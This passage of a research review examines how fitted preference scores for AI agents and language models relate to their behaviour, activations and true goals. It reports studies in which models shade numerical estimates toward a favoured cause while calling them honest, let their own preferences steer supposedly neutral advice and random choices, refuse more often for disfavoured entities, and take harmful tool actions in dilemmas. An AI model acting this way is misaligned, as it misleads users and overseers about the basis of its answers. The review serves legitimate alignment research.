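The number of pipelines is another limitation. Brown and Young could train 298 agents because each was small. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) compares five training paths for language models. All begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers. One path stops there, and the others add direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning, or both in either order. Swapping the order of DPO and GRPO is the same kind of comparison as reversing two maze goals. But five paths are too few to fit a table of overlaps, and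 the design usually puts balanced data before the final stage so that the model starts that stage without a strong preference. Testing for blocking would require a model that already favours part of what the next stage rewards.

A more basic difficulty is that latent policy gradients assume that two agents with the same score for every object will respond in the same way to the same further training, however they acquired those scores. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) reports evidence against a similar assumption for language models. The models were matched on instruction following, refusals and capability after supervised fine-tuning, but they still diverged after identical further training. How they diverged depended on the data they had seen at the end of pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. Those criteria are much coarser than a full set of scores, so models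 matched on hundreds of pairwise choices might diverge less. If they still diverged, predicting their later preferences would require latent variables that cannot be inferred from their present choices.

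## Comparing fitted preferences with other behaviour and with activations

Researchers have tested fitted scores against more pairwise choices. If the scores describe something more general about a model, they should also predict its behaviour when it isn't given two options, and something inside the network should correspond to them. Nearly all the evidence on both points comes from language models.

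### Answers, advice and refusals

Mazeika and colleagues asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum, and checked whether each answer matched the option with the highest fitted score. The share that matched rose with capability and exceeded 60% for the largest models. The test is fairly demanding, because if one painting scored 1 point above nine equal rivals, a Boltzmann-rational model would name it only 23% of the time.

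In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' preferences affect the help they give users. They fitted Elo scores to five frontier models' choices among 72 entities that could receive donations. In separate conversations, a simulated user asked the models which of two entities to give money to. The rank correlation between the preference scores and scores fitted to this advice was 0.94 to 0.98. When the user asked how to divide $100,000 among 36 of the entities, the correlation was 0.80 to 0.91.

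The questions "which do you prefer?" and "which should I donate to?" are similar and were asked about the same pairs, which makes the first result less surprising. The request for advice also described the decision as subjective, which may have encouraged the models to use their own preferences. Still, nobody told them to, and a user who wanted neutral advice would have received the model's own ranking.

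The models often refused to advise. Slama and colleagues repeated each request until they got an answer, up to 100 times, and counted the attempts. All five models refused more often when the entities had low scores, with rank correlations between 0.57 and 0.83. Training that made a model cautious about controversial organisations could have produced both the low scores and the refusals, so the scores need not have caused the refusals.

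The evidence that fitted preferences predict how well a model does a task is much weaker. Slama and colleagues gave the models 9,427 yes-or-no questions about short passages and told them that correct answers would win money for a particular entity. Two models were more accurate when they favoured the entity, with rank correlations of 0.55 and 0.64. One showed a weak opposite tendency, and two showed no relationship. In the model with the 0.64 correlation, accuracy rose only from 88.9% for the least preferred entities to 89.5% for the most preferred. Differences this small can still produce a consistent ordering when there are thousands of questions per entity.

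Slama and colleagues found no significant effect on longer tasks that required web searches or computer hacking. They compared each model's five favourite entities with its five least favourite, with at most 1,325 attempts for each group on the search tasks and 400 on the hacking tasks. If half the attempts succeeded, chance could produce gaps of about 4 percentage points on the search tasks and 7 on the hacking tasks, so an effect as small as the one on the reading questions would have gone unnoticed.

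### Writing for a preferred outcome

Zhou and Ackerman tested more directly whether preferred outcomes motivate a model. Seven models wrote essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese. Each model did every task twice, each time for a competition in which a sponsor would fund a stated outcome if the model's text won. The outcome came from the top third of the model's fitted scores in one prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three other language models judged which text was better without seeing the outcomes.

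The judges compared 8,400 pairs of texts and had no overall favourite in more than half of them. In the remaining pairs, the high-scored outcome produced the better text 51.2% of the time, with a 95% interval from 48.7% to 53.6%. Of all pairs, the high-scored side won about 24% and the low-scored side about 22%.

Other changes to the prompt had clear effects on the same tasks:

| Difference between the two prompts | Side counted | Win rate |
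|---|---|---|
| High-scored or low-scored outcome | High-scored | 51.2% |
| Plea for maximum effort, or none | Plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | World-class | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome, or no outcome | Harmful | 40.5% |

The plea for effort shows that the models could write better and that the judges could tell. Length explains part of the improvement, since the incident reports grew by 66 words on average and the judges tended to favour longer texts. But even after Zhou and Ackerman adjusted for length, the essays had deeper arguments and the translations were more fluent.

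These comparisons rule out several explanations for the null result. The plea for effort easily beat the standard prompt, so the models were able to write better essays and the judges could detect differences in quality. High-scored outcomes did no better than the standard prompt. Letting the models reason before writing the essays made no difference, so they did not simply need time to consider the outcome. Even at the top of its interval, the effect of a preferred outcome is less than a seventh of the effect of a plea for effort.

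A smaller effect remains possible, perhaps only for extreme outcomes. Win rates did not rise steadily with the gap in scores, but the 10% of pairs with the widest gaps had the highest win rate, 57.3%. With roughly 390 untied pairs, this is almost three standard errors above 50%. But it is also the highest of ten noisy figures, so confirming it would require a new experiment with only the widest gaps.

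Most of the low-scored outcomes were also good. In three of the four domains, both outcomes saved lives. For example, the model might write to save 60 humans in one prompt and a single jellyfish in the other. Without a null option, the scores cannot show whether a model would prefer a low-scored outcome to nothing. The harmful outcomes did lower writing quality, which suggests that models may respond to outcomes they would reject outright. However, the models strongly disfavoured some of the political policies, such as expanding the death penalty, and a larger gap in scores did not reliably improve the writing there either.

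The plea for effort is also an instruction, and language models learn to follow instructions. It is useful for checking the judges, but its effect is a poor guide to how strongly an incentive should affect the models. An incentive known to affect these models would be a fairer comparison, and the harmful outcomes are the closest the experiment has to one.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that preferences that look misaligned are not necessarily a safety concern. Some of these preferences would be alarming if they guided behaviour. For example, *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum post about the experiment, reports that models valued people from sub-Saharan Africa much more than people from Western Europe. The null result is reassuring about effort on writing tasks, but the donation advice shows that a preference can influence the advice users get without affecting effort.

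### When the answer decides the outcome

In a competition, the model's writing is only loosely linked to the outcome, because the model has to write well and then win. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) studied cases in which the answer itself decides the outcome. In one, a user asked for an accurate estimate of the number of spots on all living giraffes and added that a bet with a friend depended on it. Money would go to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other.

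Most models gave different estimates depending on whether a high or a low estimate would benefit the good cause. In one example, the good cause would receive the money if the estimate was below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 first calculated 54 million, then revised its figure to 48 million, 41 million and finally 36 million, while repeatedly describing its estimates as honest.

Another experiment compared preferences with choices that were supposed to be random. Betley and colleagues asked models to rate 100 weekend activities, then separately asked them to break a tie between two activities for a user by choosing at random. The correlation between a model's ratings and how often it picked each activity was 0.81 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.46 for Claude Opus 4.8. It was close to zero when the models could use a coin-flipping tool.

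The models may have been choosing what they thought was best for the user. Ratings of the user's welfare correlated with GPT-5.5's choices at 0.80, almost as strongly as preference ratings did. Preference ratings usually matched the models' choices slightly better, but the two sets of ratings were too similar to separate cleanly. Both sets were direct ratings rather than scores fitted to pairwise choices.

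Betley and colleagues report that models put more work into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient, which goes against Zhou and Ackerman's null result for writing. The transfer experiment was exploratory, but it involved carrying out an action instead of writing a text, so the null result may not extend to agents.

Preferences can also change when other players are involved. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the weights inferred from standard preference questions with those inferred from strategic games. The weights on the partner's payoff and on the environment were higher when inferred from the questions than from the games. The weight on inequality was almost zero in both cases. Preferences fitted to questions may therefore describe how a model answers similar questions better than how it plays a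 game.

### From a choice to a harmful action

Jaipersaud and Creager found that their scores for goals and harms partly predicted how Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct resolved dilemmas between the two. They also tested whether the model would act on its answers.

After the model had answered a dilemma with a single letter, they told it to act by calling one of two software tools. They also inserted each letter in turn, so that they could observe what followed an answer the model would rarely give. It took the harmful action 98.1% of the time after the letter for harm and 3.4% of the time after the letter for refusal. If *w* is the probability that it picks the harmful letter, the probability of a harmful action is then:

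P(harmful action) = 0.034 + 0.947*w*

These two constants predicted the actions in new dilemmas almost as well as a fit that let them vary between dilemmas. The test was narrow, though, because the AI could see what appeared to be its own answer and only had to repeat it in another format. The result is therefore better evidence of consistency within a conversation than of a lasting motive.

Jaipersaud and Creager next placed 94 of the dilemmas in fictional scenarios. The story lowered the log-odds of choosing harm by about 7.5, and by roughly the same amount in every dilemma, as if it had raised the score of refusing. The ranking of the dilemmas partly survived, with a rank correlation of 0.69. How often the model chose harm then depended heavily on how it had to respond and what it had to work out:

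| What the model had to do | Harmful choice or action |
|---|---|
| Pick one of two labels | 37.5% |
| Describe its next action in a sentence | 47.8% |
| Call one of five tools | 73.8% |
| Act in a mailbox, with the harmful option spelled out | 45.3% |
| Act in a mailbox, with the facts open but the option left unstated | 25.4% |
| Act in a mailbox after finding the facts itself | 2.8% |

In 84% of its attempts, the model neither took the harmful action nor refused, so the last figure does not mean that it nearly always refused. About one in six of the remaining attempts was harmful. Only about 53 of the 1,880 attempts were harmful, fewer than one per dilemma, which is too few to show much about whether the harmful actions followed the scores for goals and harms. Results from the simpler settings suggest that the scores can help rank dilemmas by risk, while the rate of harm depends on the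 setting.

All these results come from one model released in 2024. A more capable agent would probably find the facts more often, so the 2.8% rate in particular is a poor guide to current systems.

### Reading scores from activations

Behaviour can show whether scores predict anything else, but not whether a network computes something like them. For that, researchers examine its activations, the numbers a network calculates on the way from its input to its output. At each layer, Google's Gemma-3-27B represents every token, a word or piece of a word, as a list of 5,376 numbers. A linear probe predicts a score from such a list by multiplying each number by a fixed weight and adding up the results:

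predicted score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₅₃₇₆*x*₅₃₇₆ + *b*

Here the *x* values are the activations, and fitting finds the weights *w* and the constant *b*. The weights also define the direction in activation space in which the predicted score rises fastest.

Mazeika and colleagues trained probes to predict the mean and variance that Thurstone's model assigns to each outcome. For larger language models, the probes explained choices almost as well as scores fitted directly to those choices.

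Gilg and colleagues studied the same question in more depth, using scores fitted to choices among 6,000 tasks. They took the activations at the marker that ends the user's message, when the network has processed the whole task but has not begun to answer. They used 4,000 tasks to fit the probe and another 1,000 to choose the strength of a ridge penalty. Without the penalty, Gemma's probe could reproduce all 4,000 scores and still fail on new tasks, because it has more weights than there are tasks to fit it on.

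On the last 1,000 tasks, the predictions correlated with the fitted scores at 0.867 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.943 for Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-122B. When Gilg and colleagues held out whole topics, such as mathematics or fiction, the correlations were still 0.834 and 0.872.

A high correlation does not show that the network represents preference. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* points out that the activations might represent only that a task is a maths problem, and the model might favour maths problems. The probe would then be predicting scores from the task's content. To check this, Gilg and colleagues trained another probe on the output of a text encoder, a network that turns text into numbers describing its content. This baseline predicted the scores less accurately than the activation probe for both models, and the difference was larger on unseen topics.

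However, the baseline was a different network and may have described the tasks less well. Stronger evidence comes from keeping the task the same and changing what the model prefers. After an instruction such as "you adore cheese", the change in the probe's predictions for tasks about cheese correlated at about 0.95 with the change in the model's choices. In another test, two versions of a ten-sentence biography differed in one sentence, which described the subject as fascinated or bored by a topic. Among 50 tasks, the one on that topic had the largest change in predicted score in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen.

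### Steering a choice

A probe can pick up information that the network never uses. Researchers test for this by steering, which means changing the activations while the network runs and seeing how its output changes.

An early example involved an agent trained to find cheese in a maze, like the one in Langosco and colleagues' experiments. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) describes a "cheese vector", the difference between the agent's activations in a maze with cheese and in the same maze without it. Subtracting this vector made the agent ignore the cheese. But a vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first maze. The vector therefore seems to represent where the cheese is rather than how strongly the agent favours it.

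A second vector came from opening a path to the top right corner of the maze. Adding it drew the agent more strongly towards that corner, and often did so in other mazes too. The paper suggests that the network tracks how much priority to give the corner, a quantity closer to a score.

Gilg and colleagues used the direction from their probe to steer Gemma's choices between two tasks. They added it to the activations for the words of one task and subtracted it from those for the other, changing each by up to 6% of the average activation size. This moved the probability of choosing a given task from about 1% to about 99%. A random direction of the same size had no effect.

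The researchers chose the 6% limit on changes to the activations after seeing the results, partly because larger changes made the model less coherent. The exact endpoints may therefore slightly overstate the effect, but the effect is too large to be explained by the choice of limit. Changing the activations for only one of the two tasks moved the probability about half as far as changing them for both.

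Steering worked best at layer 23, but the probe was most accurate at layer 32. A further experiment suggests why. Gilg and colleagues replaced the activations at the end-of-message marker with those from a prompt that gave the same two tasks in the opposite order. Replacing a single layer's activations had almost no effect up to layer 24, reversed more than half of the choices between layers 28 and 34, and had almost no effect from layer 35 onward. The network seems to compare the tasks first, store its choice at the marker and then read it from there. Part of what it stores is a position, such as "the second task".

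The same direction was not necessary for the choices. When Gilg and colleagues removed it from the activations throughout the prompt, 98% to 99% of the choices stayed the same. Removing a random direction changed more choices. The network probably has other ways to compute the choice, so the direction can control preferences without being the only place where the network represents them.

The result also did not carry over to the larger model, Qwen-3.5-122B. The probe was more accurate there, but steering moved the probability of a choice by only 6 percentage points, compared with 94 on Gemma. Making the change up to 40 times larger did not help much. This trial used only ten pairs of tasks, but it shows that accurate prediction does not guarantee control. Qwen sends each token through only some of its parts, which Gilg and colleagues suggest may make it harder to steer.

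### Preferences of other personas

A language model's preferences change when a prompt gives it a persona (a character to play). Gilg and colleagues fitted separate scores to Gemma's choices under prompts for six personas, including a mathematician, a slacker and an "evil" character who enjoys cruelty. They then applied the probe trained on Gemma acting as an ordinary assistant, without refitting it.

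The probe's predictions had a correlation of +0.243 with the evil persona's scores, even though those scores had a correlation of −0.146 with the assistant's. If the probe detected only what the assistant would like, the first correlation should have been negative too. The direction therefore seems to represent, in part, how much the current persona favours a task. Steering along it also worked under all six prompts, moving the probability of a choice from about 5% to 95% on average.

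A correlation of 0.243 means that the probe accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the evil persona's preferences. Probes also carried over the preferences of the persona they were trained on. When Gilg and colleagues trained a probe on one persona and applied it to another, its predictions correlated at 0.67 with the first persona's scores and at 0.43 with the second's.

In another comparison, Gemma had already written a reply that fulfilled either a harmful request or a harmless one. When Gemma acted as an assistant, the scores predicted from its activations were 4.52 points higher for the harmless tasks, but under the evil prompt they were 1.15 points higher for the harmful tasks. The text encoder received the same conversations, including the prompt, and still gave the harmless tasks higher scores. This difference is good evidence that Gemma's activations contain more than a description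 of the text, but the clean reversal occurred only on Gemma and only after the reply. On Qwen, the gap shrank, but the harmless tasks still scored higher.

Probes gave mixed results on personas that came from training instead of a prompt. A probe trained on the ordinary version of Llama 3.1 8B predicted the preferences of all 11 of Maiya and colleagues' character-trained versions better than the ordinary model's own scores did. But when Gilg and colleagues trained Qwen-3.5-122B to be a sadist, a probe from the original model correlated at −0.10 with the sadist's scores, and a probe from the sadist correlated at 0.05 with the original model's scores. Further training may have given the model a new representation of its preferences, or larger models may keep personas more separate. Training models of both sizes in the same way would help distinguish these explanations.

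### Choosing without trying harder

Gemma's choices depend on something like a score, but in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, models did not write better essays when the prompt named a high-scored outcome. These findings are compatible. A network choosing between two tasks has to compare them, so a change in how it represents either one can decide its answer. An essay prompt names only one outcome, and the network can write the whole essay without using any information about how good that outcome is.

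Most of the behavioural evidence fits this explanation. Preferences clearly affected which charity a model recommended, which activity it picked and on which side of a threshold its estimate fell. These all involve selecting one answer over another, as does refusing. Preferences had tiny and inconsistent effects on reading accuracy, and no detectable effect on writing. The harmful outcomes and the money transfer are exceptions.

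Training may explain the difference. Slama and colleagues suggest that developers train models so heavily to be helpful that the models perform well whoever benefits, which leaves little room for preferences to affect quality. Alternatively, they suggest that the preferences are associations learnt from text, strong enough to settle a comparison but unconnected to effort. The first explanation implies that preferences might affect performance more in a model with less helpfulness training. Comparing versions of one model from different stages of training could test this.

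The two bodies of evidence also come from different models and kinds of option. Gilg and colleagues steered choices between tasks on Gemma, which was not among the seven models that wrote for the competition. A direct test would combine the experiments in one model. Researchers would first check that steering activations on the words for an outcome changes how often the model chooses it. They would then apply the same steering to those words in the sponsor's offer and have judges compare the essays. If the choices changed and the essays did not, the same model would show a gap between preference and effort.

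A maze agent chooses an object by pursuing it, so this gap cannot take the same form. Effort would instead be the distance the agent is willing to walk. Brown and Young's scores average over that distance, but the same mazes could be used to test whether an agent passes a nearby blue ring to reach a red cross ten steps further away, and whether it accepts longer detours when the difference in scores is larger.

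## What choice data cannot settle

Scores that predict an agent's choices can still misdescribe its goals. A single score per option combines the agent's goals with its ability to pursue them, its expectations about what will happen and how consistently it follows the same rule, all of which affect its choices.

### An object the agent cannot see

Two hypothetical maze agents always reach one of two objects, a red cross or a black diamond. The selective agent recognises both and takes the cross nine times out of ten. The short-sighted agent favours both equally, but because the walls are also black, it recognises the diamond in only 20% of mazes. It takes each object half the time in those mazes and always takes the cross in the rest. It therefore reaches the diamond in 10% of mazes and the cross in 90%, as the selective agent does. The two objects' scores differ by 2.20 for both agents,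 even though only the selective agent prefers the cross.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a general version of this problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe an agent as a reward function plus a planner, which is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skills, errors and biases. Observers can learn the policy, but for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. This is true because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the same policy. So even if researchers knew what an agent would do in every possible maze, they could not deduce its reward function from this alone.

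For an agent that walks to red crosses, at least three odd explanations fit perfectly:

- Nothing is worth anything to the agent, and its planner produces this policy regardless.
- Each step it takes is rewarding in itself, and its planner picks the most rewarding next step.
- Each step it takes is bad in itself, and its planner picks the worst next step.

Choosing the simplest explanation does not rule out these three. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest program that outputs both the planner and the reward function. Any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the policy, and these three contain almost nothing else, so they are among the simplest available. Simplicity also does not distinguish a reward function from its opposite, because a competent seeker of red crosses and an agent that hates red crosses but always does the worst thing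 for itself need programs of about the same length. Program length depends on the programming language, so the argument assumes a language in which operations such as reversing a sign are short.

They also argue that the true explanation of human behaviour is much more complex than these rivals, because people have many biases and disagree about what counts as rational. This argument may not apply to a maze agent, whose errors could be few and simple. But the three odd explanations are just as short for a maze agent, so simplicity would still not identify the right one.

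Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that preferences are unknowable. People often agree about what someone else wants, so they must share assumptions that go beyond what they observe, which the paper calls normative assumptions. For a maze agent, two plausible ones are that it does not try to fail and that its goals do not depend on the colour of the walls. Another is Boltzmann-rationality, which treats occasional choices of the lower-scored option as noise and any consistent failure to reach an object as a low preference for it. This assumption is wrong for the short-sighted agent.

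### Fitting errors alongside preferences

A less rigid approach is to list the errors an agent might make and estimate them together with its preferences. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, from October 2026, tries this on three language models in three games. Depending on the game, the players contribute to a shared fund, contribute to prevent a collective loss, or draw on a shared resource that can run out. Each game lasts up to five rounds, and the prompt states the rule the partner follows.

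The fitted preferences are weights on money, inequality and the environment, plus the share of the money weight that goes to the partner's earnings. Five more parameters describe imperfect decisions: how closely choices follow the calculated values, how heavily the model discounts later rounds, how often it looks only one round ahead, whether it tends to repeat its last action, and how often it picks at random.

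The researchers prompted the models to hold specific values, then compared the intended weights with the fitted ones. Across 23 sets of instructions, the correlation between the two was between 0.87 and 0.92 in each game, but individual weights could still be far off. When the instructions were to care only about the environment, the target environmental weight was 1. The fitted weight averaged 0.99 in the collective-loss game but 0.42 in the shared-resource game.

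The joint fit predicted unseen choices better than a fit that assumed near-perfect planning, and better than one that fixed the preferences at their intended values and estimated only the errors. A fit from one game, applied to another without adjustment, usually predicted choices at least as accurately as the assumption that the model pursued its instructions optimally.

The error terms improve prediction, but this does not show that they separate errors from preferences correctly. A model may contribute little to the fund because it gives little weight to its partner or because it does not look ahead. Which explanation the fit supports depends partly on its starting assumptions, which favour good planning, and the paper acknowledges that the separation is not unique. The last round of each game gives cleaner evidence because there is nothing left to plan for. Even there, the models earned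 more for themselves than their answers to standard preference questions had implied, so poor planning cannot fully explain that gap.

A similar model for mazes would give each object a recognition rate as well as a score. But it could not distinguish the selective agent from the short-sighted one using their counts of 90 and 10, because both explanations fit those counts exactly.

### Costs and probabilities

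Beliefs cause a similar ambiguity. Suppose a language model has to call a patient ill or healthy and is indifferent between the two. That indifference alone does not show whether the model puts the chance of illness at 50% and treats both errors as equally bad, or puts the chance at 10% and treats a missed illness as nine times as bad as a false alarm.

In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models separately for probabilities and decisions in cases concerning heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in infants. A model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision. The researchers combined its stated probabilities with its decisions to estimate the relative costs it gave to false alarms, missed illnesses and deferrals. They used the same softmax formula as for scores, but with expected costs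 instead.

They then calculated how often each model had made the decision with the lowest expected cost:

| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs fitted to its decisions | Fitted, with the true probability in the prompt | Fitted, with its own probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 89.8% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 99.2% | 100.0% |
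| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 90.6% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 98.8% | 94.5% |

The models were poor at describing the costs behind their own decisions. Part of the difference between the first two columns is automatic, since the researchers fitted the costs to the decisions. Some of the agreement is also trivial, because in some tasks the models almost always deferred. A deferral cost near zero explains those decisions but reveals little about how the model weighs the two errors.

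The last column raises a more serious problem. The models deferred less often when the prompt included a probability, as if the penalty for deferring had risen. But that probability was each model's own estimate from a separate conversation, so it added no evidence about the patient. If the models had already been combining it with fixed penalties, repeating it should have changed nothing. Either the prompt changed the penalties, or the models had not been acting on the probabilities they stated.

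Yamin and colleagues also tested whether the fits could predict the effect of new instructions. When they told a model which costs to use, the predicted and actual improvements in its decisions correlated at 0.56. When they gave it the true probabilities and assumed that its costs stayed the same, the correlation was −0.26. Refitting the costs to the new decisions raised the correlation to 0.75, but the prediction then relied partly on the result it was meant to predict. Treating beliefs and preferences as separate therefore worked reasonably well for instructions about costs but failed for information about probabilities.

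The fitted costs were not sensitive to random errors in the stated probabilities. Noise that shifted the probabilities by about 10% on average changed the typical cost ratio by at most 2.5%. That check would not detect a model that always states a 10% chance but chooses as if it were 50%.

Another option is to change the choice model. Suppose a person compares two three-step clips of a maze agent, one ending beside the goal and the other in a dead end. Both earn a reward of −0.3, so a model that counts only the reward within a clip cannot explain why the person prefers the first. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) add the person's estimate of the reward still to come to the reward within the clip. They prove that for a general class of preferences, this recovers a suitable reward function even when the person's beliefs about the environment are wrong. The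 guarantee covers people who choose by this total or by the reward within the clip alone, but not every way of choosing.

### Mistakes of the wrong kind

An agent may see every object and know exactly what will happen, but make mistakes in a different pattern from the one the Bradley–Terry formula assumes. Suppose an agent values objects A, B and C at 10, 1 and 0, and for every pair picks the worse object in 20% of mazes, however large the difference in value. The best-fitting scores are then 0.97, 0 and −0.97. These scores rank the objects correctly but space them evenly, even though the gap in value between A and B is nine times the gap between B and C.

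This matters when someone uses the scores to predict choices that involve risk. A coin toss between A and C is worth 5 to this agent, five times as much as B, but according to the scores it is worth the same as B.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from an agent's actions, usually by assuming that the agent is optimal or Boltzmann-rational. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out how much error in that assumption a method can tolerate. They proved that assuming Boltzmann rationality still leads to the right optimal policies if, in every situation, the agent takes the best actions most often and every other action at least occasionally, whatever the pattern of its mistakes. For the inferred reward to rank all policies correctly, the agent must actually be Boltzmann-rational, and researchers can be wrong only about how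 noisy it is. A method that assumes the agent is always optimal can tolerate no error in that assumption.

The short-sighted agent fails even the easier condition, because it usually walks past a nearby black diamond to reach a distant red cross even though it favours both equally.

Wrong assumptions about time can also distort estimates of an agent's preferences. Suppose an agent takes a blue ring two steps away instead of a red cross ten steps away. If we ignore the cost of each step and assume that the agent discounts by 5% per step, the rate used in Brown and Young's training, the cross must be worth less than about 1.5 times the ring's value. But if the agent learnt to act as though the discount were 20%, the cross could be worth almost six times the ring's value. Skalse and Abate proved that with a wrong discount rate, or a wrong model of what actions do, nearly all methods are no longer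 guaranteed to find the right optimal policies. Their proof concerns exact recovery, and they expect small errors to do little harm. Because Brown and Young placed objects at random, a wrong discount rate should distort the gaps between scores more than the ranking.

Even with a correct noise model, several reward functions can fit the choices equally well. In a maze where the agent always starts four steps from a red cross, one reward function might give 1 for reaching the cross. A second might give the same reward, but also add 1 for each step towards the cross and subtract 1 for each step away. Without discounting, the total reward for every route from the start to the cross is 4 higher under the second function, so choices between these routes cannot show whether the agent values progress towards the cross or only reaching it.

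In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved how far this ambiguity extends. With unlimited Boltzmann-rational comparisons of whole routes, researchers can identify the reward function except for changes like the one above and rewards for moves the agent can never make. Comparisons of partial routes remove the ambiguity about progress. Both results depend on the exact form of the noise, because Boltzmann noise reveals how much better one route is than another, while noiseless choices reveal only which is better.

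The ambiguity is mostly harmless in a familiar environment, because an agent that values progress and one that values arrival will both go to the cross. It becomes a problem when the environment changes. For example, if every move in the test mazes succeeds, the agent's choices there cannot show how it would value slipping sideways on ice. Skalse and colleagues proved that when rewards can depend on where an action leads, common kinds of data may leave the reward almost completely undetermined wherever actions have new effects.

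### Two rules in one agent

An agent may also follow different rules at different times. Suppose a maze agent goes by shape in 60% of mazes and by colour in the other 40%, depending on some detail of the maze that nobody recorded. By shape, it prefers crosses to pluses and pluses to rings. By colour, it prefers red to blue and blue to black. We can measure how much it values an object by the number of extra steps it would walk to get it:

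| | Extra steps when it goes by shape | Extra steps when it goes by colour | Average extra steps | Average win rate | Bradley–Terry score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black cross | 10 | 0 | 6.0 | 60% | 1.24 |
| Red plus | 1 | 2 | 1.4 | 70% | 1.55 |
| Blue ring | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 20% | 0 |

On average, the agent values the black cross most, and it chooses the cross over each other object in 60% of mazes. But the Bradley–Terry fit ranks the red plus first, because the agent always chooses the plus over the ring.

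Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the unrecorded detail a hidden context. They proved that when researchers sample all pairs equally often, a Bradley–Terry fit to such data ranks options by their average win rate against the others. The Borda count, a voting rule that gives candidates points for their place on each ballot, produces the same ranking. The fitted scores follow the order of the win totals because the best fit makes each option's expected number of wins equal its actual number, and a higher score always means more expected wins when every pair counts equally.

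They were mainly concerned with human feedback, where the hidden context may be who is answering. If most students are well off and mildly prefer that a chatbot not mention a grant for poor students, the fitted model will give mentioning the grant a low score, however valuable the information is to the few who need it.

In the maze example, the scores predict that the agent will take the red plus over the black cross 58% of the time, but it does so only 40% of the time. This error is easy to notice with three objects, but with 24, a few such errors would barely affect the average loss.

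A better formula would not solve the problem. Suppose the black cross were worth only 2 extra steps when the agent goes by shape. The agent would make the same choices, but the average value of the cross would fall to 1.2, below that of the red plus. No method that uses only these choices can be right in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, in general, comparisons affected by a hidden context may not contain enough information to rank options by expected utility. They also describe a harmless case, in which the Bradley–Terry ranking agrees with expected utility because the context adds independent random variation to each option's value, with the same well-behaved distribution for all of them.

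They suggest estimating a mean and a variance for each option, as Mazeika and colleagues do with Thurstone's model. In the maze example, giving the black cross a high mean and a very large variance would fit the choices almost perfectly. The large variance is a useful sign that the agent treats the cross inconsistently, but the mean is less reliable because it would put the cross first even if the cross were worth only 2 steps.

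Siththaranjan and colleagues turn the variances into a test by calculating the share of all variation in value that comes from differences between the options' means. In human comparisons of chatbot replies, the share was 0.89 when people judged helpfulness and 0.77 when they judged harmlessness, but it fell to 0.53 when the two sets of comparisons were combined without labels.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues extended the result from the order of the scores to their values, and to pairs sampled unequally, in *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (November 2026). They trained a small language model to predict which of 12 outcomes would follow when a simulated robot arm pushed a cube. Once the model was accurate, they continued training it on comparisons. A judge saw the real outcome, which acted as the hidden context, and picked whichever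 of two candidate outcomes was closer to it.

An outcome that never happens can still win such comparisons by resembling what does happen. In one experiment, training with a Bradley–Terry loss therefore moved 33 to 43 percentage points of probability onto outcomes that never occurred in any simulated run of the same push. Collecting more comparisons did not help, but a loss that accounted for the judge's rule avoided this error with the same comparisons. The experiment tested predictions rather than goals, and used one task and one model. However, the distortion comes from the Bradley–Terry loss and how the comparisons were produced, so it could affect other fits too.

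Shi and colleagues drew most candidates from the model's own predictions, so some pairs came up much more often than others. In 107 of 153 situations, the best-fitting scores no longer followed the order of average win rates. Unequal sampling can also change the ranking in the maze example. If researchers test the black cross against the red plus more than twice as often as each of the other pairs, the cross moves into first place, although the agent has not changed. Mazeika and colleagues' algorithm also samples pairs unequally. If a model's preferences depend on a hidden context, its ranking may therefore partly reflect which pairs the algorithm chose.

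### Measurements that would help

A low score may mean that the agent cannot find an object, so a gap between two objects' scores is not evidence of a preference until researchers have checked that the agent can recognise both. One check is to repaint the walls white so that black objects stand out. The short-sighted agent should then reach the black diamond in about half the mazes instead of 10%, while the selective agent should stay near 10%. This check works only if wall colour does not affect the agent's goals. White walls could also confuse a network trained on black ones, so researchers would first have to confirm that the agent can still reach a lone red cross. Putting a black diamond alone in a maze is easier, but it settles the question only if the agent reaches the diamond reliably, since an agent that fails may be able to recognise the diamond but not want it.

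When a language model chooses between tasks, a task's high score may reflect the model's confidence that it can do the task. The model might choose to write a poem over a proof because it expects to get the proof wrong. Researchers could ask it how likely it is to succeed at each task and include the answers in the statistical model of its choices. Yamin and colleagues' results suggest asking in a separate conversation and leaving the answers out of the choice prompt, since mentioning a probability can change the choice. Comparing the stated probabilities with the model's success rates would also help. If a hint that makes the proof easier also makes the model more likely to choose it, expected success was probably part of the original preference.

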